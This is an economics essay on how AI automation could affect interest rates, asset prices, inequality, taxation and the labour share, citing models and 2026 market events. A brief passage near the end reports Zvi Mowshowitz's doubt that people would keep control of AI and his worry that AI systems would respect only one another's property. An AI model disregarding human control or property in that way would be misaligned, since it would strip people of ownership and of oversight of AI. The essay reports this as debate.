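R = ρ/(1 + θW)

where ρ is impatience, W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 6% and θ is 0.5, the rate is 4% when wealth is 1 and 2% when wealth is 4.

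AI delays the usual fall in the return on capital by supplying the extra labour that extra machines need. The return stays level until AI is limited by data, electricity or what firms can absorb. The economy can therefore settle in either of two states, one with little capital, hardly any AI and a high interest rate, and the other with a lot of capital, a lot of AI and a low interest rate. Owners are rich enough to keep building if the capital stock is above a threshold between the two states, but below it they let the stock shrink back.

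Investors who judged returns correctly would never take the economy from the low state to the high one, because owners are not yet rich enough to accept the lower return. The move happens only if investors overestimate returns, for example by believing that capital will earn six percentage points a year more than it really will. They then bid up shares until $100 of equipment is worth perhaps $150 on the stock market, and companies can profit by selling shares to buy more equipment.

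The results disappoint, and investors slowly learn from them. After t years their overestimate has shrunk to

x = x₀/(1 + ht)

where x₀ is the original overestimate and h is how fast they learn at first. If h is 0.1, it takes ten years for the six points to become three. If h is 0.5, it takes two.

If the capital stock passes the threshold in time, share prices fall but the machines remain, and the economy reaches the high state. If confidence fails first, share prices drop suddenly, owners no longer replace every machine that wears out, and the capital stock shrinks back to its original size. Interest rates rise during the boom because companies want so much money to invest. They end up lower than at the start only if the boom succeeds.

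The owners fund the boom by consuming less while it lasts, and they buy at prices based on returns they never get. Wages never fall below their starting level, even after a crash, and they are higher in the high state although the labour share is lower. But this result depends on the generous assumptions that everybody keeps a job and no worker has a pension invested in shares. Part of the rise in wages also comes only after AI reaches its limits. If AI could expand without limit, wages would stop rising once firms began to use it, while the owners' income kept growing.

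The January version of Caballero's model has the same two states, but the boom does not require a mistake. If investors become optimistic together, high share prices lead to investment that makes owners richer and lowers the return they require, which justifies the prices. A loss of confidence can also cause a crash without any bad news about the technology. In the July version, overvalued shares always fall eventually, and the outcome depends on whether they fall before or after the economy passes the threshold. During the boom, the required return falls in the January version and rises in the July version.

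Caballero's numbers are only illustrations, so we can't use the model to estimate how much capital would be enough. A boom in AI chips would need to reach that amount quickly, because graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI, lose about 30% of their value each year, according to a finding cited by Trammell and Patel. At that rate, chips would keep only about 17% of their value five years after a failed boom, though the buildings and power lines would last longer.

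### AI shares as insurance against lost wages

People might pay a high price for AI shares even if they expected a poor return. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, argues that households can use these shares as insurance. If AI takes their income, AI companies will probably be paying much larger dividends when households most need the money.

In Chen's main example, a "singularity", or sudden leap in AI, has a small chance of happening each year. The leap makes the economy 50% larger but halves the share that ordinary households receive, so their consumption falls by 25%. With risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to them as before. Dividends from AI companies also rise to 3.2 times their former level, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%.

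| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares, price as a multiple of dividend | Other shares | AI shares if one singularity in five causes extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 |

With no chance of a singularity, AI shares and other shares would both sell for about 9.5 times their dividend. A 1% yearly chance of one would almost triple the price of AI shares. The risk of extinction lowers that price, because investors buy AI shares as insurance against a singularity and can't use the payout if they don't survive.

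AI shares are so valuable in this model because households can't buy the best insurance. Much of the gain from a singularity goes to founders, private investors and companies that don't exist yet. If households could own part of that gain, most of the premium on listed AI shares would disappear. A credible government promise to share out the gains would also lower it.

AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline. In a preface, Chen lists its flaws, including an incorrect proposition about when households would try to block AI. The share prices in the table don't depend on that proposition.

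It is harder to know whether real investors think this way. Chen notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015, but higher profits explain part of that. The people who would most need the insurance often don't have it. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. In Maresca's 2026 model, frightened workers can't buy shares, so they push up bond prices instead.

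### The shares of late 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic became the first large AI developer to sell shares to the public. It priced them at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. The offering raised $81 billion by selling 980 million shares, about 5% of the company, so it gave households access to only a small part of the private AI wealth in Chen's model.

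The $1.5 trillion price was based on expectations of many years of growth. If investors require 10% a year and Anthropic pays no dividends for ten years, its value has to reach $3.9 trillion by then. If dividends then grow 5% a year, the first year's payment has to be about $195 billion. Anthropic's total annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was only $68 billion.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that they fell as low as $73.85 the following week, then recovered to $106.45 by the end of the month.

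Other AI shares were already falling. Between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia lost 47.5% of its value, the Nasdaq Composite 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6% (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). On 4 December, the Nasdaq fell another 2.4% to 24,187, and Nvidia fell another 7.8% (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*).

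The share price formula shows how a modest change in expectations could cause a fall this large. If investors require a 9% return and expect dividends to grow 6% a year, a share paying a $3 dividend is worth $100. If they lower their growth forecast to 5%, it is worth $75. The share loses 47.5% of its value if the gap between required return and growth widens from 3 percentage points to 5.7.

Lower growth forecasts fit the news of 4 December better than higher interest rates do. Treasury yields fell that day, which by itself should have raised share prices. Xinhua reported that OpenAI's revenue had barely changed in two months and was nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter. Nvidia had problems of its own, including a late quarterly report and an inquiry by senators into where its chips had gone.

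Anthropic's shares rose 4.1% to a record on the day an index of chip companies fell 6.4%, according to *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (商业侦探社, 2026). So investors had not turned against every AI company. But Anthropic was due to join the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December, and funds that copy the index would have to buy its shares regardless of its prospects.

The fall could be the loss of confidence that Caballero describes, but it doesn't show that the boom has failed, because in the July model share prices also fall in a successful boom. The outcome in that model depends on how much capital companies have already built. AI shares can give households the protection Chen describes only against job losses that come with rising AI profits. On 4 December the government reported that American employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, and households that held Nvidia shares as insurance lost money that day.

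### Ordinary houses

Trammell and Patel expect owners of ordinary houses to gain little from automation. A cheap house doesn't help build or run robots and computers, and the very rich won't compete for a million family homes around Kansas City as they might for a luxury like the world's most beautiful beach.

On this argument, most of a typical house's value comes from an ageing building and, in cities, from being close to other people, while the land itself can be cheap. The median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of Montana pasture at about $920 an acre. This matters most to poorer families, because property makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans.

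Robots could also make new houses cheaper, which would lower the price of old ones. Suppose a $411,000 house consists of a building worth $250,000 and a site worth $161,000. If robots halved construction costs, nobody would pay more than $125,000 for the old building, and the site would have to rise in value by 78% for the owner to break even.

AI might raise land prices where building is restricted. If a city doesn't allow more homes, cheap construction adds few, and buyers may just use what they save on building to bid more for sites. Rognlie found that housing accounted for the long-run rise in the net capital share, which suggests how valuable scarce sites can become even without AI.

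Living close to other people may also keep its value. People without jobs would have no use for a short commute, but they would still want to live near family, friends and good beaches, and they might have more money to spend on it. High house prices near AI companies would not prove this, because those companies still employ well-paid people who need to live nearby.

House prices also depend on interest rates, which Trammell and Patel's argument leaves out. A house that saves its owner $20,000 a year in rent, after upkeep, is worth $400,000 if buyers require a 6% return and expect rents to grow 1% a year. If the required return falls to 4%, as it might in Caballero's high state, the same house is worth $667,000, even though it is no more useful than before. If instead the required return is 14% and rents grow 4% a year, it is worth $200,000.

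### Land and energy

Natural resources bring their owners about 5% of the world's income, according to Trammell and Patel. They think this share may stay low for a long time, then rise towards 100% if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. Machines would then be plentiful, but the sites and energy they need would be scarce.

How much the share rises depends on how easily other inputs can replace natural resources. The table uses the production formula from the beginning of this report, with natural resources in place of labour. It assumes that resources start with 5% of income and that all other inputs then grow tenfold while the supply of resources stays the same.

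| Elasticity between resources and everything else | Resource share (from 5%) | Income from each acre or other unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34% | 48 times as much |
| 1 | 5% | 9 times as much |
| 2 | 1.6% | 3 times as much |

Landowners get richer in all three rows, even where their share of income falls, because the economy grows so much. Barnett's forecast of very low wages relies on a case like the one in the first row, in which AI workers compete with people for land and energy.

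One objection is that the supply of useful resources is not really fixed. Better technology could make more deserts usable and get more energy from the same sunlight, and Trammell and Patel expect that machines may one day work at sea and in space. New supply would hold down the price of the land already in use. The 5% figure also leaves out most of the value of urban land. Land under business parks might become more valuable with automation, but if companies could run robot factories anywhere, they would have no reason to pay extra for a particular city.

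Land's expected scarcity might add little to its price today, because high interest rates make distant income almost worthless. Suppose everybody knows that an acre of Montana pasture will earn an extra $1,000 a year from solar panels, starting in 30 years. If investors require a 6% annual return, that income is worth about $2,900 now, three times the pasture's current price, but it is worth only $140 if they require 14%.

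## Who would own the wealth

If income from shares, land and machines replaced wages, people's incomes would depend on what they owned. Trammell and Patel argued in a December 2025 essay that this would make incomes more unequal than ever, and that the gap would keep growing unless governments taxed capital heavily.

In their view, saving by the rich used to limit itself because extra machines needed workers, which raised wages and lowered the return on capital. That limit would disappear if machines needed no workers. If capital's share of income then rose to 100%, a family's share of income would depend only on its share of the capital and the return it earned on that capital.

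### How unevenly people own capital

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth, a figure they corrected from 0.83 in January 2026. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own.

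If all income came from capital and everybody held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

People own different mixes of assets. Trammell and Patel expect automation to raise the value of companies far more than that of ordinary houses, and the rich own most of the companies.

| American households, by wealth | Part of all publicly traded shares they own |
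|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

If all the households in each group owned the same amount, these figures would give a Gini coefficient of 0.90. The true figure must be higher, because ownership within each group is unequal too. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini might settle at about 0.95 even if everybody then saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

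Ownership of private companies is even more concentrated, because most people can't buy their shares. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

### Whether the labour share has to reach zero

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, thinks a labour share of zero is a knife-edge case, meaning that it follows only if several conditions hold exactly. Albrecht reports and shares this view. For the share to reach zero, either people must be worse than machines at everything by any measure, including comparative advantage, or capital must keep earning enough to be worth adding to for ever. Krier also distrusts long forecasts because each added assumption can change the result, a remark that appears in *Dos Capital*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's long reply to Trammell and Patel.

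In a later essay, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell answered the objection by pointing out that the labour share falls towards zero in every standard model if automation goes far enough. Machines would outnumber people and earn their owners more in total than workers earn, just as people outside Italy together earn more than Italians do. In a January note to the original essay, Trammell and Patel added that people might still work after full automation, and even earn very high wages.

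Whether labor's share of income falls to exactly zero makes little difference to the richest. The next table assumes that people own all capital in the same proportions as they now own publicly traded stock, and that everyone earns the same wage.

| Labour share | Income of the richest 1% | Income of the poorest half |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% of the total | 30% of the total |
| 30% | 38% | 16% |
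| 5% | 51% | 3.5% |
| 0% | 54% | 1% |

A labour share of 5% would more than triple the income of the poorest half, compared with no wages at all. The gain would be much smaller if most of the remaining wages went to a few famous performers. But almost all of the rise in inequality happens before the labour share falls to 5%, so Krier's objection doesn't remove the problem.

### Why the gap would keep growing

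Even a small difference in saving rates adds up over generations, as the example of the thrifty AI agent showed. The rich already save a larger share of their income than other people do.

The rich also tend to earn higher returns. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, apparently because a large fund can afford better managers and invest in more kinds of assets. Trammell and Patel think the spread of private companies will widen this difference. When most of a firm's value lies in secret technology, outsiders can't easily tell what the firm is worth, and publishing the details would help its rivals. Large investors can send experts to inspect it, but small investors can't, so they will pay less for the shares and the firm has less reason to go public. It would have even less reason if the public had hardly any money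 to invest.

AI might reverse this by making private firms easier to value or by pooling small savings cheaply. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public was a small step in that direction.

New companies now also break up old fortunes, since founders and early employees keep much of the wealth they create. If AI systems started the companies instead, that wealth would go to whoever owned the AI.

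Appetite for risk would still matter even if everybody had the same AI adviser. Suppose an investment either doubles your money or loses 60% of it each year, with equal chances. On average it gains 20% a year. But somebody who puts everything into it and has one good year and one bad year turns $100 into $200 and then $80. Somebody who invests a third of their wealth each year and keeps the rest in cash ends up with about $107. A third is the stake given by the Kelly rule, which makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Trammell and Patel note that if people have equal saving rates and equal access to investments, those who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the end.

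Inheritance would matter much more than it does now. A 25-year-old with no money can earn a wage and save some of it, but in a fully automated economy they would have only what relatives or the government provided. Anybody who spent an inheritance could never earn it back, and neither could their children. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital. Charitable foundations could also grow. American law requires them to spend about 5% of their assets each year, but this would barely slow their growth if capital returned several times that much.

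People who lived longer would also keep their money longer. If parents passed nothing on until they died, their children might be poor for most of their lives and then enormously rich for the last twenty or thirty years.

### Why poor countries would stop catching up

For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest ones. They have many workers who produce little for lack of good equipment, so a factory with modern machines can raise output a lot. Trammell and Patel argue that this advantage would disappear once factories no longer needed workers.

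Suppose one country has $100,000 of capital per person and another has $10,000. If capital earns 10% everywhere and both countries save half of what it earns, their capital grows 5% a year. The poorer country gets richer, but its income per person stays at a tenth of the richer country's.

Countries with valuable natural resources might do better. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But foreigners own a large part of poor countries' resources, including about half of South Africa's. Even if the poorest countries owned every mine and oil well in the world, these probably wouldn't bring them much more than 5% of the world's income for a long time.

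### A worldwide tax on capital

Trammell and Patel propose a tax on capital that takes a larger percentage from larger fortunes. They accept that it would slow growth more than a capital tax does today, because growth in an automated economy would come mainly from saving, but they think the tax is worth the slower growth. Taxing what the rich spend would also reduce inequality, but only redistributing capital would keep ownership of the economy spread among many people.

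Owners can avoid such a tax by investing elsewhere. Suppose an investor has $100 of machines in each of two countries, and one country raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines in place and reinvests all the returns in the country with the lower tax. At a return of 5% a year, that country takes more than eight years to have twice as much as the other. At a return of 100%, it has three times as much after one year.

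Full automation would make moving easier in other ways. Owners of machines that quickly wear out or become obsolete must soon replace them, and can put the replacements anywhere. A robot factory would need no skilled workforce nearby. Some factories might even run at sea or in space, outside any country's borders.

So the tax would have to apply nearly everywhere. There is some precedent for forcing tax havens to cooperate. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. That worked partly because Switzerland is small. Today a haven's economy can't grow very large without more workers, but a haven full of robots could attract so much capital that it outgrew the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make international agreements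 easier to monitor and enforce, but they call this hope tenuous.

### Who would really pay the tax

Albrecht objects that a capital tax would hurt workers for as long as people still worked, even if every country joined in. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% a year after tax. If governments take half of what capital earns, savers won't fund new machines until machines earn 10% before tax. As old machines wear out, each worker has less equipment and produces less, so wages fall.

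For a small tax, the percentage fall in wages equals the percentage rise in the cost of capital, multiplied by the capital share and divided by the labour share. If capital costs 1% more, wages fall by 0.67% when the capital share is 40%, and by 4% when it is 80%. The tax therefore lowers wages more as automation advances.

Giving the tax revenue to workers would not solve this. In an economy that earns $100, of which workers receive $40, a 1% rise in the cost of capital lowers total wages by 60 cents, and the tax that caused it raises at most 60 cents. Even if workers received all the revenue, they would be no better off, and a large tax would leave them worse off because the economy would have lost so many machines.

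Albrecht also sees a contradiction in the case for the tax. Trammell and Patel expect capital to multiply without limit because robots can build robots and go anywhere, but a tax on capital falls on its owners only if they can't respond by building less.

This argument depends on savers refusing to accept less than 5%. Owners who kept saving anyway, out of habit or a liking for wealth, would bear more of the tax. The argument also describes the long run, and owners would pay most of the tax until the stock of machines had shrunk. Zvi adds that Albrecht asks whether workers end up with more, while Trammell and Patel ask whether the rich end up with a smaller share of the total. A capital tax could reduce the rich's share without leaving workers with more, since owners in Albrecht's model finish with less capital. Once wages had almost disappeared, the tax could not lower them much further.

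### Governments that depend on wages

Governments would lose revenue from the shift from wages to capital long before full automation. European Union governments tax income from work at 37.0% and income from capital at 19.6%, according to *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026). Each 1% of national income that moves from workers to owners therefore reduces their revenue by about 0.17% of national income.

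Bastani and colleagues built a model of the EU economy in which machines take over another 5% of all tasks in private business and another 2.5% in public services such as schools and hospitals. Output grows 12%. Tax revenue also grows, but more slowly. If governments provide as much extra health care and education as people want at their new incomes, the yearly deficit rises by 0.87% of output. If they provide only as much as before, the deficit falls by 1.54% of output. Governments could expand these services by 7.3% without a larger deficit, but people would want 11.3% more.

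The result is worse for a country whose machines belong to foreigners. If foreign investors pay for all the new capital, the deficit rises even when public services don't grow, because the owners spend their profits abroad and may pay their taxes there too. Such a country would have trouble both catching up and paying for schools.

Raising taxes on work would help less and less. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, give a formula for the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of the economy's output:

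s/(1 + εs)

The most that a tax on wages can raise depends on the labour share and on ε, which measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, but only 9.5% when it is 10%. The United States collects about 25% of its output in taxes of all kinds. Once the labour share fell below about 29%, no tax on wages could raise that much, even at the revenue-maximising rate of 87.5%.

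### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood would replace most of this revenue with a tax on consumption. The tax would have to add about 37.5% to prices to raise as much as American governments now collect in total.

A consumption tax interferes with saving less than a capital tax does. Suppose somebody has $100 to spend now or invest for 20 years at 10%.

| | What the money buys now | What it buys after 20 years |
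|---|---|---|
| No tax | $100 | $673 |
| 25% tax on consumption | $80 | $538 |
| 50% tax on investment returns | $100 | $265 |

The consumption tax takes a fifth of the money's value whenever the owner spends it, so waiting still multiplies what the money buys by 6.7. The tax on returns takes nothing if the owner spends at once, but more than 60% if the owner waits. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time levy on existing wealth.

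In an economy without wages, a consumption tax could make people's consumption almost equal. Suppose one person can afford $1,000 worth of goods and another can afford nothing, and the government shares the tax revenue equally between them. A tax that doubles prices leaves them with $750 and $250 worth of goods, and one that multiplies prices by ten leaves them with $550 and $450. In this model the tax doesn't reduce production, because machines do all the work and the reward for saving stays the same.

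In practice, people would avoid such a high tax by buying on the black market, making more things at home, or postponing spending if they thought a later government might cut the rate. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that once a consumption tax has gone as high as it can, some tax on capital is justified despite its drawbacks. Until then, they would tax households' use of AI or robot cleaners, but not the chips and robots that firms use in production.

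Soon after Trammell and Patel's essay appeared, the economist Tom Holden responded by arguing for consumption taxes. He thought only inequality in consumption mattered, so large holdings of capital didn't need to be broken up. In January 2026, Trammell and Patel agreed that in an economy run entirely on capital, a flat consumption tax with equal payments to everybody would discourage neither spending nor saving. But they argued that capital would still end up in very few hands, and its owners might use it to gain political power. To prevent that, a person's future tax bill would have to rise faster than their wealth.

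Consumption can be hard to define. Somebody who buys a newspaper company to influence elections has made an investment, at least for tax purposes. Zvi thinks many uses of great wealth would look like this, and that a tax on human spending would also favour AI systems, which don't consume in the usual sense.

### Taxing inheritances and land

Trammell and Patel favor inheritance taxes because people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves. People would have spent about half of what they leave if they had lived longer. An inheritance tax should therefore reduce saving by less than a tax on living people would, and the revenue could give every baby some starting capital.

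Zvi doubts that there would be many inheritances to tax. An AI good enough to do all work might well cure ageing, and then the richest people would never die. If they did die, a tax high enough to matter would give them strong reasons to find ways around it. Trammell and Patel also suggest making the rich spend a minimum amount each year so that their fortunes can't outgrow everybody else's. Zvi dislikes this idea because people who had to spend vast sums would probably waste them.

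Land is easier to tax because nobody can move it or stop producing it. If an acre brings in $1,000 a year and the government takes $800, the acre is still worth farming. But if the government took more than $1,000, nobody would want to own it. A tax on natural resources therefore can't raise more than their 5% share of income, which is a fifth of the share of output that the United States now collects in taxes. Taxing city land would add to this, and the limit would rise if land and energy became scarce, as in Barnett's model.

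Korinek and Lockwood would apply the same principle to other things in fixed supply, such as radio frequencies, satellite orbits and data that nobody can copy. They would also tax profits beyond what a company needs to make its investment worthwhile. These profits could be very large if a few firms controlled AI, but they are hard to distinguish from a reward for taking risks. Suppose ten companies each spend $10 billion on a new kind of AI, and only one succeeds and earns $100 billion. Together the ten have only broken even, although the winner's profit looks excessive. If a government took most of that profit, the ten would lose money overall, and fewer companies would try next time.

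### If AI systems own the capital

All of these taxes are designed for an economy in which people own the capital and eventually spend what it earns. Korinek and Lockwood also consider one in which AI systems own everything, or a few owners already have all they want and their AI reinvests the rest. A tax on human consumption would then miss most of the economy, and the government would have to tax the AI's capital directly.

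In one model, taxing AI is like harvesting a growing tree. If the government takes more now, people get more now, but less is left to grow. In the simplest version of the model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually about 4%, regardless of what the AI wants or how productive it is.

Suppose an AI system has $120 billion left at the end of a year, after spending on its own goals, and its capital grows 20% a year before tax. A 4% tax gives people $4.8 billion in the first year, and their income then grows about 15% a year. An 11% tax gives them $13.2 billion in the first year, but their income then grows only about 7% a year. After about 13 years, the lower tax gives people more each year. The higher rate can still be best if the value people place on extra income falls faster as they get richer than the simple version assumes, because they would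 rather have more money while they are still relatively poor.

The model assumes that a government can make the AI pay. Zvi thinks this is the main weakness of the whole debate, including Trammell and Patel's essay. Their conclusion follows easily if people survive, keep control of AI, remain the main owners of capital and can rely on the law to protect it. But property rights have often not survived much smaller upheavals. Zvi is also more worried than Assadi that AI systems would respect only one another's property.

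Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about government. They argue that redistribution should get easier after full automation, since nobody would need high pay to motivate them to work hard, and voters tend to find inherited fortunes less fair than earned ones. People would lose the power that comes from being needed at work, but they might still be able to cause enough damage that governments would have to listen to them. Trammell and Patel give engineered viruses as an example of the destructive power that AI could spread widely.

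The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit replied in a comment on the essay that a virus threatens people much more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. A government that feared its citizens for this reason might try to have fewer of them, or watch them more closely. Kulveit also expects soldiers, police and officials to become unnecessary at about the same time as other workers. Governments now depend on those people's cooperation, but could do without it if machines did their jobs.

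If people did keep control, preventing poverty would cost far less than preventing inequality. In an economy a hundred times as large as today's, with the same population, a 1% tax would pay everybody today's average income. Zvi would be content with something like that, even if other people owned galaxies. Patel would not, and thinks it would be hard to justify the heirs of today's AI investors owning galaxies.

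## Work valued because a person does it

Who owns the machines would matter less if people could keep earning good wages. Some people might, even after machines could do every job as well, because customers sometimes want a person to do the work. Chess programs have long been stronger than any human player, yet people spend more money in total to watch humans play than to watch programs.

A human-intrinsic good is a good or service that buyers value partly because a person provides it. Concerts and football matches are clear examples. Nursing, teaching and waiting at tables may be too, but this is hard to judge while machines can't do those jobs properly. In Restrepo's model, the cost of compute caps workers' pay for supplementary work. That cap doesn't apply to work that customers won't accept from a machine.

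### How a weak preference could take over the economy

Even a weak preference for human services could bring workers nearly all income, as Philip Trammell showed in the Forethought essay on labour as a luxury. In his example, a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods the person has and L is the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1, so people would much rather give up the services. An extra unit of machine-made goods adds 10e^(−K) to satisfaction, and an extra unit of human services adds e^(−L). Both amounts shrink as people get more.

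Prices are proportional to these amounts, because otherwise people could gain by buying less of one thing and more of the other. The labour share is then

Le^(−L) / (Le^(−L) + 10Ke^(−K))

Suppose L stays at 1, because the number of people doesn't grow, while machines make more and more.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Value of one more unit of them | Value of one more unit of human services | Labour share |
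|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 99% |

Between the last two rows, the quantity of machine-made goods doubles but their price falls by more than 99%, so people spend almost nothing on them. Human services then provide about 6% of people's satisfaction and account for 99% of their spending.

Human services are also a luxury in this example. When K is 5, somebody with less than 38% of the average budget buys none. Somebody with the average budget spends 52% of it on them, and somebody with ten times that budget spends 81%.

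Standard growth models leave this out because they treat everything an economy makes as a single output, which people can either consume or turn into new machines at a fixed rate. In such a model, workers keep a high share of income only if a shortage of labour limits the production of machines as well as consumer goods. But hardly anybody cares whether a person built the machine that made their fridge. Trammell suggests separate formulas for the two kinds of production, so that robots can be produced without human labour while consumers still want human singers. Most models also assume, for simplicity, that rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same way, which rules out luxuries.

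Households seem to treat labour as a luxury. The economist Joachim Hubmer found that richer American households spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. But labour's share of US income fell as the country got richer, because new technology kept making capital more useful.

### Why Trammell still expects the share to fall

The services most clearly valued because a person performs them are a very small part of the economy today. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of US GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%. As ordinary goods become cheap, people could spend their money on many things besides these services.

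Some goods are in fixed supply, just as people are. Mining alone accounts for 1.2% of US GDP, slightly more than the arts. Natural beaches, old paintings, cleared flight paths for private jets and anything under patent will also stay scarce. A rich person could spend their next dollar on any of these instead of a concert.

Rivals may also keep spending on contests, where success depends on having more than the other side. If two companies in a lawsuit both double their use of AI lawyers, neither gains an advantage, but either would risk losing by cutting back. In Trammell's central case, doubling the supply of such a service lowers its price by no more than half, so total spending on it doesn't fall. Lawsuits may be an exception, because once both sides have argued their case thoroughly, the outcome depends on the evidence. In war, by contrast, if the larger force almost always wins, one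 more robot soldier stays valuable however many there already are, and military spending could come to dominate the economy.

Other wants may have no limit. People might always pay for more years of life or for research into new products. Somebody who thinks each extra happy mind makes the world better could spend any amount on creating artificial minds. In principle, one very rich person with such a want could push the capital share to 100%.

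Human services also take up the customer's time. Trammell gives a second formula for this:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

Here L is the fraction of time a person spends with a human provider, and N is the quality of what machines offer. Time with a person is always worth 1, and time with machines is worth N(1 − e^(−K)). If N is 2, people stop wanting time with a human provider once K passes 0.69, even if it is free. Some passengers already prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber, and the rich ones wouldn't take the Uber even if it were free. Losing a job gives people more time, but it doesn't change which way of spending an hour is best.

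Perhaps the most important of these reasons is that people keep inventing new products. In the first formula, no quantity of machine-made goods can provide more than 10 units of satisfaction. Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that singers would one day earn all the income, since people could only want so many horses, yurts and cheeses. A thousand years later, singers earn almost none of the income, largely because cars and smartphones offer things that no number of horses could.

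Another version of the formula allows for this by replacing the first term with N(1 − e^(−K/N)). Here N is now the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can provide, and new inventions raise it. Suppose K grows tenfold while human services stay at 1.

| | K | N | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 9% |
| More of the same goods | 100 | 10 | 99% |
| New goods as well | 100 | 100 | 1% |

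The same growth in machine-made goods can therefore give workers almost everything or almost nothing, depending on how fast inventors find new uses for machines. AI that could do research would presumably speed up invention. Trammell compares human labour to Coca-Cola Original, whose share of US soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% as other companies invented new drinks. The comparison may understate how much people care about one another, and Trammell accepts that inventors might never find a replacement for watching Lionel Messi.

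### Jobs that a machine could already do

The economist Alex Imas is more hopeful. In *What will be scarce?*, he predicts that spending will move to a "relational sector" that includes care, teaching, hospitality and craft. He cites research that attributes over 75% of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes, and less than a quarter to price changes. Starbucks tried running its cafés with more machines and fewer staff, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas. Imas claims only that the labour share will stay well above zero, not that it will hold steady.

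Trammell replied in the comments that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People today are hundreds of times richer than people were then but still spend close to nothing on performers. Billionaires' purchases today are evidence of what people want when they get richer and the range of goods stays the same, but that range will change.

Imas also points out that relational work already employs nearly 50 million Americans. But most of them do things no machine can yet do. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) makes this point about hospitals, where somebody still has to insert drips and change sheets no matter how cheap diagnosis becomes. We therefore can't tell from the number of nurses how many patients would insist on a human nurse.

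Jobs that machines took over long ago are better evidence. The player piano dates from 1895, but hotels and bars still hire pianists, as EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* notes. The United States has more than 200,000 musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850. A reader objected that there are about half as many musicians per person as in 1900, because the population has grown more than four and a half times and the number of musicians only two and a half times. The job of accompanying silent films disappeared.

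EIG also argues that tablets for ordering automated the work of waiters more than a decade ago, yet 1.9 million Americans still wait tables. This is weaker evidence, since tablets can't bring the food. Expensive restaurants are less likely to use tablets, which is more telling because one would expect it if human service is a luxury.

### What people pay for a human maker

Most people say they prefer human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a person than for work by AI. Experiments with real money have mostly found a much smaller premium, or none.

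In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 Americans read the first part of a short story. Half believed the author Jason Brown had written it, and the other half were told ChatGPT had. Both groups read the same story, written by GPT-4. The readers then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending.

Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, a modest difference, and found it less authentic. But the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents, or 1.1%, and the groups were about equally willing to type for a few minutes to get the ending. Although 36.6% of readers said they would pay more for human writing, the label made almost no difference even to their offers. One weakness of the experiment is that people made their offers halfway through the story, when they may have wanted to know what happened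 regardless of who wrote it.

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which people competed with AI to design simple computer games. It recruited 1,025 Americans as designers or buyers. The designers were 296 amateurs and 180 professionals from creative industries. Each had three rounds to instruct an AI coding agent and could test the game between rounds. The AI made its own designs from a single prompt, without testing. Buyers then stated how much they would pay to play each game for at least a minute instead of the plain version it started from.

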